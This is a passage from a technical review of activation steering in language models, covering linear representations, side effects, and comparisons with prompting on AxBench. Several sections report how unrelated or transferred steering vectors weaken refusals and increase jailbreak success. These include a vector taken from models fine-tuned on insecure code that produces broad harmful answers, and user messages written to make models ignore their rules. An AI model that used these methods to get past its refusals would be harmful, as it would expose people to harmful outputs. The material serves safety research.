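If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Adding the first step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is still closest in direction to Thursday. Moving one day later is therefore a rotation by about 51 degrees, which can't be done by adding the same vector to every day.

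Steering toward a particular day would still work. Adding three times Friday's vector to Monday's gives about (−1.70, −1.30), which is closest in direction to Friday, and the same push works from every other day. This test would therefore give the same result whether the model had a circle or seven unrelated directions. Subtracting Friday's vector would distinguish the two. On the circle, the opposite of Friday lies halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so a negative push would produce one of those days instead of just removing Friday.

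A linear probe can also read each day from the circle, so Hewitt regards it as a mild exception. The circle refutes the strong form of the hypothesis if each feature must have a single independent direction. It is compatible with the hypothesis if a feature may occupy a plane and only has to be readable by a linear probe.

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists further exceptions. Several models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add, and a large Llama model arranges the elements of the periodic table the same way. The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks, an older architecture, which Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences. These networks stored a token's position in concentric layers, with distance from the center indicating the position. A vector's length therefore identifies the content instead of its intensity, much as in Hewitt's first experiment,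 but here the networks learned the arrangement during training without anyone specifying it.

### Several directions for one concept

A model may also represent what people call one concept as several. Kocielnik and colleagues found this for risk-taking, where the directions that changed the models' choices were nearly independent of those that changed their descriptions of themselves. The directions researchers have found for refusal overlap more. They share a large component but produce different wording.

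Refusal can seem to depend both on one direction and on many if the directions for different kinds of refusal share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of this shared component and one of its own, where all the components are equally long and at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, yet adding either one pushes the model along the shared component and so makes it refuse. Averaging many of these directions leaves mostly the shared component, so a difference of means computed from varied requests will tend to find a single direction, whether or not the model has others.

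### The cylindrical hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea that concepts are fixed directions but drops the requirement that independent concepts be at right angles. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must let some of them overlap. Steering along one of these will also affect the concepts it overlaps with.

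In the cylinder account, the ideal push for a given text runs from its current activation to that of a fluent text that expresses the target concept. This push defines the cylinder's axis. Because concepts overlap, the push is a sum of contributions from many of them, and the parts perpendicular to the axis cancel. For example, if the first coordinate lies along the axis, the target concept might contribute (2, 1) and all the others together (1, −1), for an ideal push of (3, 0).

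A steering vector averaged over many texts will usually miss this axis slightly, and its effect depends on which side it falls. In the example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) are equally far from the ideal push, but (3, 1) leans the same way as the target concept and should help bring it out, while (3, −1) leans toward the competing concepts and may suppress it. Gao and colleagues call the helpful range of sideways directions a "sensitive sector".

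A researcher can measure how far a vector leans but can't tell from the ideal push alone which side is helpful. The same (3, 0) could be the sum of (2, −1) from the target and (1, 1) from the others, which would make the opposite side the helpful one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the general trend of steering is predictable but its effect on a particular input isn't. They report finding the predicted structure across 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods.

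The hypothesis could explain why a vector that works on average can fail on individual inputs even when the data behind it is good. But it doesn't predict which inputs will fail, so a failure on any one input can't count against it. It also assumes that concepts have linear directions, an assumption that Hewitt's experiments call into question.

### What a working vector establishes

A steering vector that reliably produces a behavior shows that later layers respond to it, at least for the model, layer, inputs and strengths tested. In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish two questions that papers on the hypothesis often conflate, which are whether a model forms a linear representation of a feature and whether it uses that representation to produce its output. Steering mainly tests whether the model uses the representation, while probing mainly tests whether it forms one. Neither method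 is enough alone, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and a steering vector can push activations along a direction that the model itself never writes to.

To show that a model encodes a concept along a direction v, a researcher needs both correlational and causal evidence for that direction. Activations on ordinary texts should have a larger component along v when the concept is present. Changing that component within its ordinary range should change the behavior associated with the concept, and removing it should stop that behavior. These results should hold on texts unlike those used to derive v.

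The refusal direction comes closest to meeting these conditions, because Arditi and colleagues found supporting evidence by reading, adding and removing it. The models very likely use this direction, even if it represents danger rather than refusal. For the "write code" vectors, the only evidence is that they change the output.

Steering therefore supports the weak form of the hypothesis, but each result applies only to the concept and model tested. The strong form is false if it requires every feature to have a single direction of its own. Bigelow's results suggest that the claims about length and addition can hold approximately over a useful range, but they are not guaranteed to hold for a new vector or a greater strength.

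## Side effects of steering

A steering vector meant to change one behavior can change others, because it alters the input to every later layer. Suppose the later layers compute politeness as an activation's first entry plus its second, and brevity as the first minus twice the second. Adding the politeness vector (3, 2) raises politeness by 5 but also lowers brevity by 1. Adding (2, 1) would raise politeness by 3 and leave brevity unchanged, but to find that vector, a researcher has to know how the model computes brevity, as well as any other behavior that should stay the same.

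Steering can also cause side effects indirectly, through the text the model writes. A model steered to write longer answers will tend to give more examples, even if the vector doesn't directly affect whatever controls examples. Some apparent side effects may instead come from an unintended difference between the texts used to compute the vector. Experiments that measure only the model's answers can't easily separate these causes.

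Researchers have usually looked for side effects using a few tests chosen in advance. One early case study from Anthropic, *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), was about social biases.

### Measuring every pair of behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviors, including thoroughness, empathy, humor and strictness in refusing, and measured how steering each one changed all the others. They used two Gemma models and a Qwen model, each with 4 to 12 billion weights.

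1. For each behavior, they computed a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept the vectors that reliably moved their own behavior the right way, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Behaviors without a working vector stayed in the study as possible side effects.
2. For each vector, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text didn't degenerate.
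3. The steered model answered 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, four times each. The prompts ranged from vague requests to borderline harmful ones, because a behavior can only change where it has a chance to appear.
4. A larger language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The average slope over all prompts is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behavior and a column for each affected one.

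If the empathy score rises by 0.1 per unit of steering strength, and the usable range runs from −2 to 2, the side effect over the whole range is 0.4 points. Measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, so steering one behavior typically moved 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In the same model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. Random vectors of the same size barely moved the scores in a small control experiment, so the side effects depend on a vector's direction as well as its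 size.

### Elaboration against terseness

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. In this pattern, each side effect is the product of two numbers, one for the steered behavior and one for the affected behavior. For example, if steering thoroughness has the number 2, steering concision has −1, and the use of examples has 0.3, then steering thoroughness should change the use of examples by 0.6, and steering concision should change it by −0.3.

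In all three models, the main pattern is a shift between elaborate and terse answers. Vectors that make a model show more initiative also make it give more examples, build up explanations in steps, and write less punchy and minimal answers. A developer who steers for almost anything in this list is likely to also change how long and detailed the answers are.

Ong and colleagues tested whether the scoring model was simply giving longer answers higher scores. Length alone explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the pattern remained after they corrected the scores for length. When they scored unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviors, the largest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, so steering seems to produce most of this structure. However, roughly half of the significant side effects come mainly from something other than the dominant pattern.

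There is strong evidence that steering changes many scores at once, but it is less certain that each score measures the behavior it is named after. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, only four behaviors met the standard for agreement that the researchers had set in advance.

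### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Cosine similarity between the steering vectors for two behaviors can't fully predict how steering one will affect the other, because it is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. Among pairs in which each behavior significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A stricter statistical test confirmed 174 of the 182 opposite-sign pairs it covered. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

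Two steering vectors can have opposite side effects on each other's behaviors, even in a linear model. Let the steering vector for thoroughness be (1, 0) and the one for disclosure be (0, 1). Suppose the later layers compute thoroughness as the first entry minus the second, and disclosure as the sum of the two. Each vector then raises its own behavior by 1. The thoroughness vector also raises disclosure by 1, but the disclosure vector lowers thoroughness by 1. The vectors' cosine similarity is 0, so using it to predict side effects would wrongly suggest there are none. Any other symmetric measure would also fail here, because it gives the pair a single number, which can't be both positive and negative.

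Most pairs don't have opposite signs, so symmetry is only part of the problem. Cosine similarity also ignores how later layers process each vector. For behaviors left out of the fit, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. The best adjusted version explained 23%, but which version was best depended on the model, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects before choosing one.

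Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, also found, for seven behaviors in four models, that the cosine similarity between two vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect that steering one behavior had on the other. The correlation between the absolute values of the two measures was 0.04, so very similar or very opposed vectors didn't have noticeably larger side effects than unrelated ones.

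### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered and the affected behavior differently. The steered behavior enters as its steering vector v. The affected behavior enters as a probe r, which reads that behavior from activations four or five layers later. Between them is a matrix W, fitted to predict the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast is

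predicted side effect = r·(Wv)

Suppose W turns a push of (1, 0) into (1, 2) by the later layer, and the probe is (1, −1). The probe's dot product with the original push is 1, which predicts an increase. Its dot product with the transformed push is 1 − 2 = −1, which predicts a decrease. Fitting the probes and W requires only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model.

The researchers tested the forecast on behaviors whose side effects were not used to make it, including only behaviors that the probes could detect reliably. Its rankings of side effects had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

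Cosine similarity, the method the forecast is meant to replace, got the sign right in 66 to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference in accuracy between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects, and it also works for behaviors without their own steering vector.

The forecast also misses most of the large side effects. The flagged tenth contained only about a fifth of the largest ones, though the forecast had the sign right for at least 90% of those it caught. A side effect's size depends mostly on how easily the affected behavior moves in general, which the forecast captures poorly. Most of the error seems to come from the probes, because replacing W's prediction with the real change in activations helped only modestly. A developer could reasonably use the forecast to decide which behaviors to test first, but not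 as a substitute for testing.

### Losing fluency and general ability

Some side effects damage everything the model does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) scored steered answers for coherence and for relevance to the question. The steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers controlled with prompts. For relevance, they averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt.

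Such averages include settings that nobody would choose to deploy. Raj instead asked how much steering a developer can get for a given loss of ability. The experiment used contrastive activation addition on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, steering seven behaviors up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best. Raj then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept the loss on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Finally, Raj retested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them. A setting passed if it still steered the behavior and stayed within the limit.

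| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, nearly all the settings still steered the behavior, and the failures came from lost ability. Some of these losses may not be real, because a test with fewer than 2,000 questions can hardly confirm that accuracy has fallen by less than one point. The steering effects were also modest, with an average change of 12 percentage points in the probability of the target answer across all the chosen settings.

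Steering with settings chosen to stay within the 3-point limit on three tests still weakened other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, and increasingly so as the push grew stronger relative to the activations. In free writing, a few steered answers from one Llama model never ended.

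*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, compared five steering methods on three models and found that reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Two differences probably explain why reasoning suffered less than in Raj's experiment. Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Their main reasoning tests were also multiple choice, whereas a mathematics problem requires a long written solution in which one slip can spoil the answer.

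### Weaker refusals

The same benchmark covers nine areas of safety. Siu and colleagues steered refusal, hallucination and bias, and measured how the results of all the other tests changed. To summarize these changes, they squared them, averaged the squares and took the square root, so increases and decreases can't cancel out. For example, changes of 3, −4 and 0 points give about 2.9.

Side effects were largest on social behaviors such as sycophancy and on moral and political judgment. One score for social behavior fell by 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reducing one kind of bias sometimes made another worse. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that overlap between concepts' directions causes these effects, but their data can't test this.

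For developers, the most worrying side effect is a loss of refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited difference-of-means vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness. They gave six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights harmful requests, both directly and with simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Depending on the trait, steering changed the share of harmful requests that a model answered, raising it by up to 57 percentage points or lowering it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually less than 15 points. A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect; for example, steering toward coordination with other AI systems made the models refuse more.

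According to Cao and colleagues in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors and SAE features can weaken refusals. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that vectors meant to reduce needless refusals or enforce an output format made jailbreaks more successful.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap with the refusal direction. In the five larger models, a vector's cosine similarity to this direction predicted its effect on one type of jailbreak, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95, but in the smallest model it did not predict the effect. Removing the overlapping component from the vectors reduced their effect on safety by only about 15 to 25%, so the overlap explains much less of the harm than the correlations suggest.

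Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their three models, where a steering vector's similarity to the refusal vector didn't predict how steering changed the refusal score. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. But one team counted successful jailbreaks while the other scored how strictly models treated borderline requests, and the two teams computed the refusal direction from different prompts. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a vector that points against the refusal direction deserves suspicion, but a vector at right angles to it hasn't been shown to be safe.

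### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector can produce the same effect without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned copies of six models to write insecure code. For each model, they averaged the difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same prompts, then added this average to the original's activations.

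Without steering, the original models gave coherent, harmful answers to at most about 4% of the requests in two test sets, which covered 16 categories of harm. Steering raised this to between 11 and 58% on one set and between 15 and 62% on the other. The steered models did worse than the fine-tuned copies in every comparison. Vectors from copies fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harmful content of the training mattered.

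These results are more direct evidence of lost refusals than of broad misalignment. Both test sets consist of harmful requests, whereas the original work on emergent misalignment found models that gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions while still refusing many direct requests for harm. The vectors also came from models trained on harmful data, so someone steering for politeness would not cause the same effect by accident. Still, the results mean that inspecting a model's weights is not enough if the developer also applies a vector from elsewhere.

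The experiment also shows that a safety score can be misleading. Harmful answers became rarer again at the highest strengths, but only because the text had become incoherent. At the highest strength tested, 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest safeguard is to reject steering settings that change the model's ordinary predictions too much. When Siu and colleagues removed this limit, side effects often more than doubled, though steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective. Conditional steering, which adds the vector only to inputs that meet a condition, avoided much of the increase in side effects. For refusal, it was as effective as unrestricted steering, with side effects close to those under the limit. It did worse for bias because the prompts resembled ordinary instructions, so the condition misidentified which inputs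 to steer.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) uses a push that depends on the activation, instead of switching steering on or off. The push is meant to be almost zero on harmless prompts and to steer toward refusal on malicious ones. For instance, if harmless activations were nonzero only in their first entry, a push proportional to the second entry would not change them. The method relies on harmless and malicious prompts having clearly different activations.

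Another approach is to repair the vector itself. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) followed up the earlier audit by learning which direction to remove from a vector, instead of assuming it is the refusal direction. They searched for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, with constraints to keep the vector's intended effect close to the original and prevent extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviors and seven conditions, six of them with jailbreaks.

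| Vector | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88 to 113% of the intended effect on average and resisted types of jailbreak that the search hadn't used. On borderline but harmless prompts, they caused at most about 4 percentage points more refusals than the original vectors. In a test on one Llama vector, dropping both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points.

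Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. In the Qwen models, however, the repaired vectors also seem to push the model toward refusal, which the search objective allows. Removing only the harmful part should have returned the success rate to its unsteered level, but the rate fell below that. The main tests covered only the three behaviors that were easiest to steer, so weaker vectors may be harder to repair.

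Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, leave the target direction alone and change how the activation moves toward it. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the other directions that matter to the model. Since nobody has a complete list of those, they estimate the cost of a change from ordinary activations:

damage = (h' − h)ᵀΣ(h' − h)

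The matrix Σ records how large the activations usually are in each direction and how their entries vary together. If Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the method's penalty is 4 for moving the first entry by 1 and 1 for moving the second by 1. Among activations with the original length and a chosen cosine similarity to the target direction, the method finds the one with the smallest penalty.

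At the same level of steering success, the method kept accuracy on general tests up to 20% higher than plain addition. But a much simpler method, which rotates the activation straight toward the target without changing its length, did almost as well. Average accuracy differed by about 0.3 points or less between the two in all four models, and steering success differed by about 2 points at most. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, and little from estimating which directions cause side effects.

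## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behavior by prompting or fine-tuning it, so researchers have to judge steering against those alternatives. Early tests compared only a few methods on a few behaviors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on long lists of concepts and has become the standard reference.

### Scoring a steered answer

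In AxBench, a model must answer a request while including an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. AxBench tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each layer had its own list of 500 concepts, taken from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the request.

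Each method answered ten new requests per concept, in at most 128 tokens. If the method had an adjustable steering strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five of the requests and scored the best one on the other five. A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for responding to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

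3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The combined score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so one bad score lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Concept | Request | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

A fluent answer that never mentions the bridge scores 0, and so does one that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question. A method that scored a perfect 2 on 45% of its answers and 0 on the rest would average 0.9.

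### Results on the two Gemma models

The table gives scores averaged over both models and both layers. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
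| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE features | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting's lead comes from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at one layer and 0.40 at the other. On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT both scored between 0.70 and 0.73.

LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) lies between steering and fine-tuning. It leaves the weights alone and edits activations, but the edit depends on the activation. With a single direction u of length 1, the formula is

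h' = h + (w·h + b − u·h)u

With one direction u, LoReFT replaces the component of the activation h along u with w·h + b. Training sets u, w and b. If u = (1, 0), w = (0, 2) and b = 1, the first entry of the activation (3, 4) becomes 2×4 + 1 = 9, giving (9, 4). If w were zero, the new component would be b for every activation, which is clamping. In practice, LoReFT uses several directions at several layers and edits activations only at the prompt's tokens.

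ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction w both to detect a concept and to produce it. A token's detection score is ReLU(h·w), where h is the token's activation. During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w times that average to every activation. With k = 2 and scores of 4, 3, 0.5 and 0, it adds 3.5w. The loss rewards responses that contain the concept and penalizes scores outside the top k, such as the 0.5 in this example, so that unrelated tokens score close to zero. After training, w can be used like any other steering vector.

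### Good detectors that steer badly

Linear probes were among the best detectors in AxBench and among the worst steering vectors. This fits the earlier finding that a detector gives less weight to noisy entries of the activation, even if the later layers depend on them. Better detection did not improve steering with SAEs either. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used the labeled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

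The high detection scores are weak evidence that the probes found anything the model uses to write about a concept. A classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. The texts with a concept evidently used recognizable vocabulary, so a probe could score well by detecting that vocabulary alone.

The concept lists may also have put SAEs at a disadvantage. The automatic labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings, and a feature with the wrong label can score 0 even if it has its usual effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

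### Vectors trained on preferences

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the gap with a new training objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS). RePS builds on BiPO, which trains a vector on pairs of responses and measures each response's probability relative to the unsteered model. The researchers suspected that this comparison keeps the steered model too close to the original, which is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 on the Gemma 2 models.

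RePS drops the comparison. Let ℓ(r) be the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to a response r. For a response r_T with the concept and a response r_O without it, training minimizes

−log σ(βℓ(r_T) − ℓ(r_O))

where σ is the logistic function. The weight β is at least 1 and grows with the unsteered model's preference for r_O. Suppose ℓ(r_T) = −1 and ℓ(r_O) = −2. With β = 1, the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31, so training has little left to gain. With β = 3, it is −log σ(−1) = 1.31, and training keeps pushing r_T up.

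A second term trains the same vector for suppression. It removes the activation's component along the vector wherever that component is positive, and rewards the model if it then prefers r_O.

On the smaller Gemma 2 model, a RePS vector at the earlier layer scored 0.756, above prompting's 0.698. Prompting scored higher in every other comparison, including 1.075 against 0.892 at the better layer of the 9-billion-weight model and 1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. On the larger Gemma 3 models, the single vector did better than LoRA and LoReFT trained with the same objective, though Wu, Yu and colleagues note that a more thorough search over training settings might have helped those two methods.

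Much of the improvement over the original benchmark came from training changes that did not involve preferences. AxBench included a vector trained by gradients, always at a strength of 1, to make the desired responses likely. It scored 0.024 on the 9-billion-weight model's middle layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues kept the same objective but drew the strength at random at each step and tuned the training settings, and their vector scored 0.788. The low AxBench score therefore reflected poor training more than a limit of steering vectors.

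### Suppressing a concept under attack

Suppression reverses the concept score, so an answer gets full marks for leaving the concept out. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested it first on ordinary concepts. They then tested it on 20 rules that a program can check, with user messages written to make the model ignore its instructions. The two tests use different concepts, so the table is best for comparing methods within each test.

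| Test and method | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack: prompt | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| No attack: RePS vector | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Attack: prompt | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Attack: RePS vector | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting worked better than steering except under attack. Its score under attack fell as the models grew, probably because larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. A steering vector adds no instruction to the text for an attacker to cancel. But steering's performance depends on the layer. At a later layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.518, slightly below the prompt.

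In another attack, the user's message contained many examples of the model breaking the rule. The vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. Placing the instruction after the message also made the model more likely to reveal the instruction.

### Editing four tokens

A vector added at every token steers the model throughout its response. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, so it affects later tokens only through attention, as in activation addition. The method also trains the steering strength together with the direction, so developers don't have to search for a strength, which usually means generating and scoring hundreds of steered responses for each new vector.

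Steering scored 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.698 for prompting, and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.060. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting still scored higher, with 1.075 compared with 0.905 for steering. Editing the activations across the whole prompt put more of the concept into the answers but lowered the overall score, because the answers got worse in other ways.

The stronger argument for editing fewer tokens comes from tests of general ability. The table gives Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on small versions of two standard tests while each method was used to try to bring an unrelated concept into its answers.

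| Method | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 74.0% |
| Prompting | 93.4% | 63.8% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 79.2% | 59.2% |
| Vector at every token | 6.9% | 39.2% |

A vector that scores well on AxBench can thus leave a model almost unable to do arithmetic. The mathematics prompts were also much longer than AxBench's, at about 1,000 tokens, and on them prompting had the best overall steering score for all three models. On the two Gemma models, the four-token edit did worse than applying the vector at every token, presumably because four tokens have less influence in a long text.

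### Imitating what a prompt does

If prompting works better than steering, one can measure how a prompt changes the activations and copy that change. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took responses that a model had written under an instruction and ran the model on them with and without that instruction. The instruction's effect, measured as the difference in activations, was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering applies a vector with equal strength at every token.

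Their replacement keeps one direction z but computes the strength from each activation:

h' = h + α ReLU(w·h + b)z

With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the formula adds 3αz to an activation of (5, 1) and nothing to an activation of (1, 1). It has the same form as a single MLP neuron. Training adjusts w, b and z so that the steered activations match the prompted ones.

The version that does this at every layer scored higher than prompting on the same concepts, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma 2 model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. On the smaller model, however, its answers were less relevant. In a separate test, the method steered three models toward traits such as sycophancy. At the same level of coherence as prompting, it scored slightly higher on two Llama models and much higher on a Qwen model, by 83.9 to 71.6 on a 100-point scale.

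Steering did less well with instructions about format. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting satisfied 85.7% of them and the best steering method 71.9%. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a vector for the general instruction cannot encode. Prompting and steering worked best together. Combining the prompt with a single-layer version of the edit raised accuracy on Gemma to 93.1%, and on a small Phi model from 72.5% to 89.8%.

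*DIAL* (2026) replaces separate vectors with one adapter, a small added network that reads the text of any instruction and computes a direction and a strength at each token. The adapter learns from a blend of the model's own predictions with and without the instruction:

p_target ∝ p_without^(1−α) × p_with^α

At α = 1, the target probabilities are those from ordinary prompting, and at α = 2 they exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the instruction raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the target at α = 2 is 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. On Gemma 2 9B, the adapter scored 1.059, prompting 1.049, and the two combined 1.198. On instructions that a program can check, the adapter alone scored at most 53.8% and prompting 72.8%.

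The next table lists scores on Gemma 2 9B for methods applied at, or compared on the concepts of, its middle layer.

| Method | Score | What it adds to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.322 | One vector at every token |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | One vector at every token |
| RePS | 0.892 | One vector at every token |
| Bao and colleagues | 0.905 | One vector at four prompt tokens |
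| *DIAL* | 1.059 | A new direction and strength at each token |
| Prompting | 1.075 | Nothing directly |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.120 | One vector per layer, with a strength for each token |

On this model, the methods that match prompting do not use fixed vectors. Small differences between the top scores mean little, because the prompting score comes from automatically written instructions that a person could probably improve.

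### Better-chosen SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. Among the features that had some direct effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches per site. They tested these on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, choosing a strength for each feature.

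At several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, scoring roughly 0.6, compared with 0.191 for SAE features in the original middle-layer test. Prompting still did better. Part of the gain probably came from easier concepts, because prompting also improved with the new labels. The choice of features also helped, since these features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels. AxBench sampled its concepts from Neuronpedia's list of labeled features, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag. Their results support the view that SAE features can steer when the labels are right, but not that an SAE will have a feature for whatever concept a developer needs.

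Arad and colleagues (2025) had already reached 0.546 on the same model by selecting features for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen found that this criterion made only a modest difference in their procedure. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly contained the right topic, so some of the failures in these benchmarks are judging errors. Even so, they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

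### What each method costs to run

Steering papers often present a vector as a way to save computing resources. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) calculates how much memory each method uses in a model with 7 billion weights. A model stores keys and values for every token in its context, so a steering prompt takes up memory in proportion to its share of the text. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token prompt accounts for about 2.5% of that memory. A steering vector adds about 0.02%, and a rank-8 LoRA at one layer adds about 0.39%.

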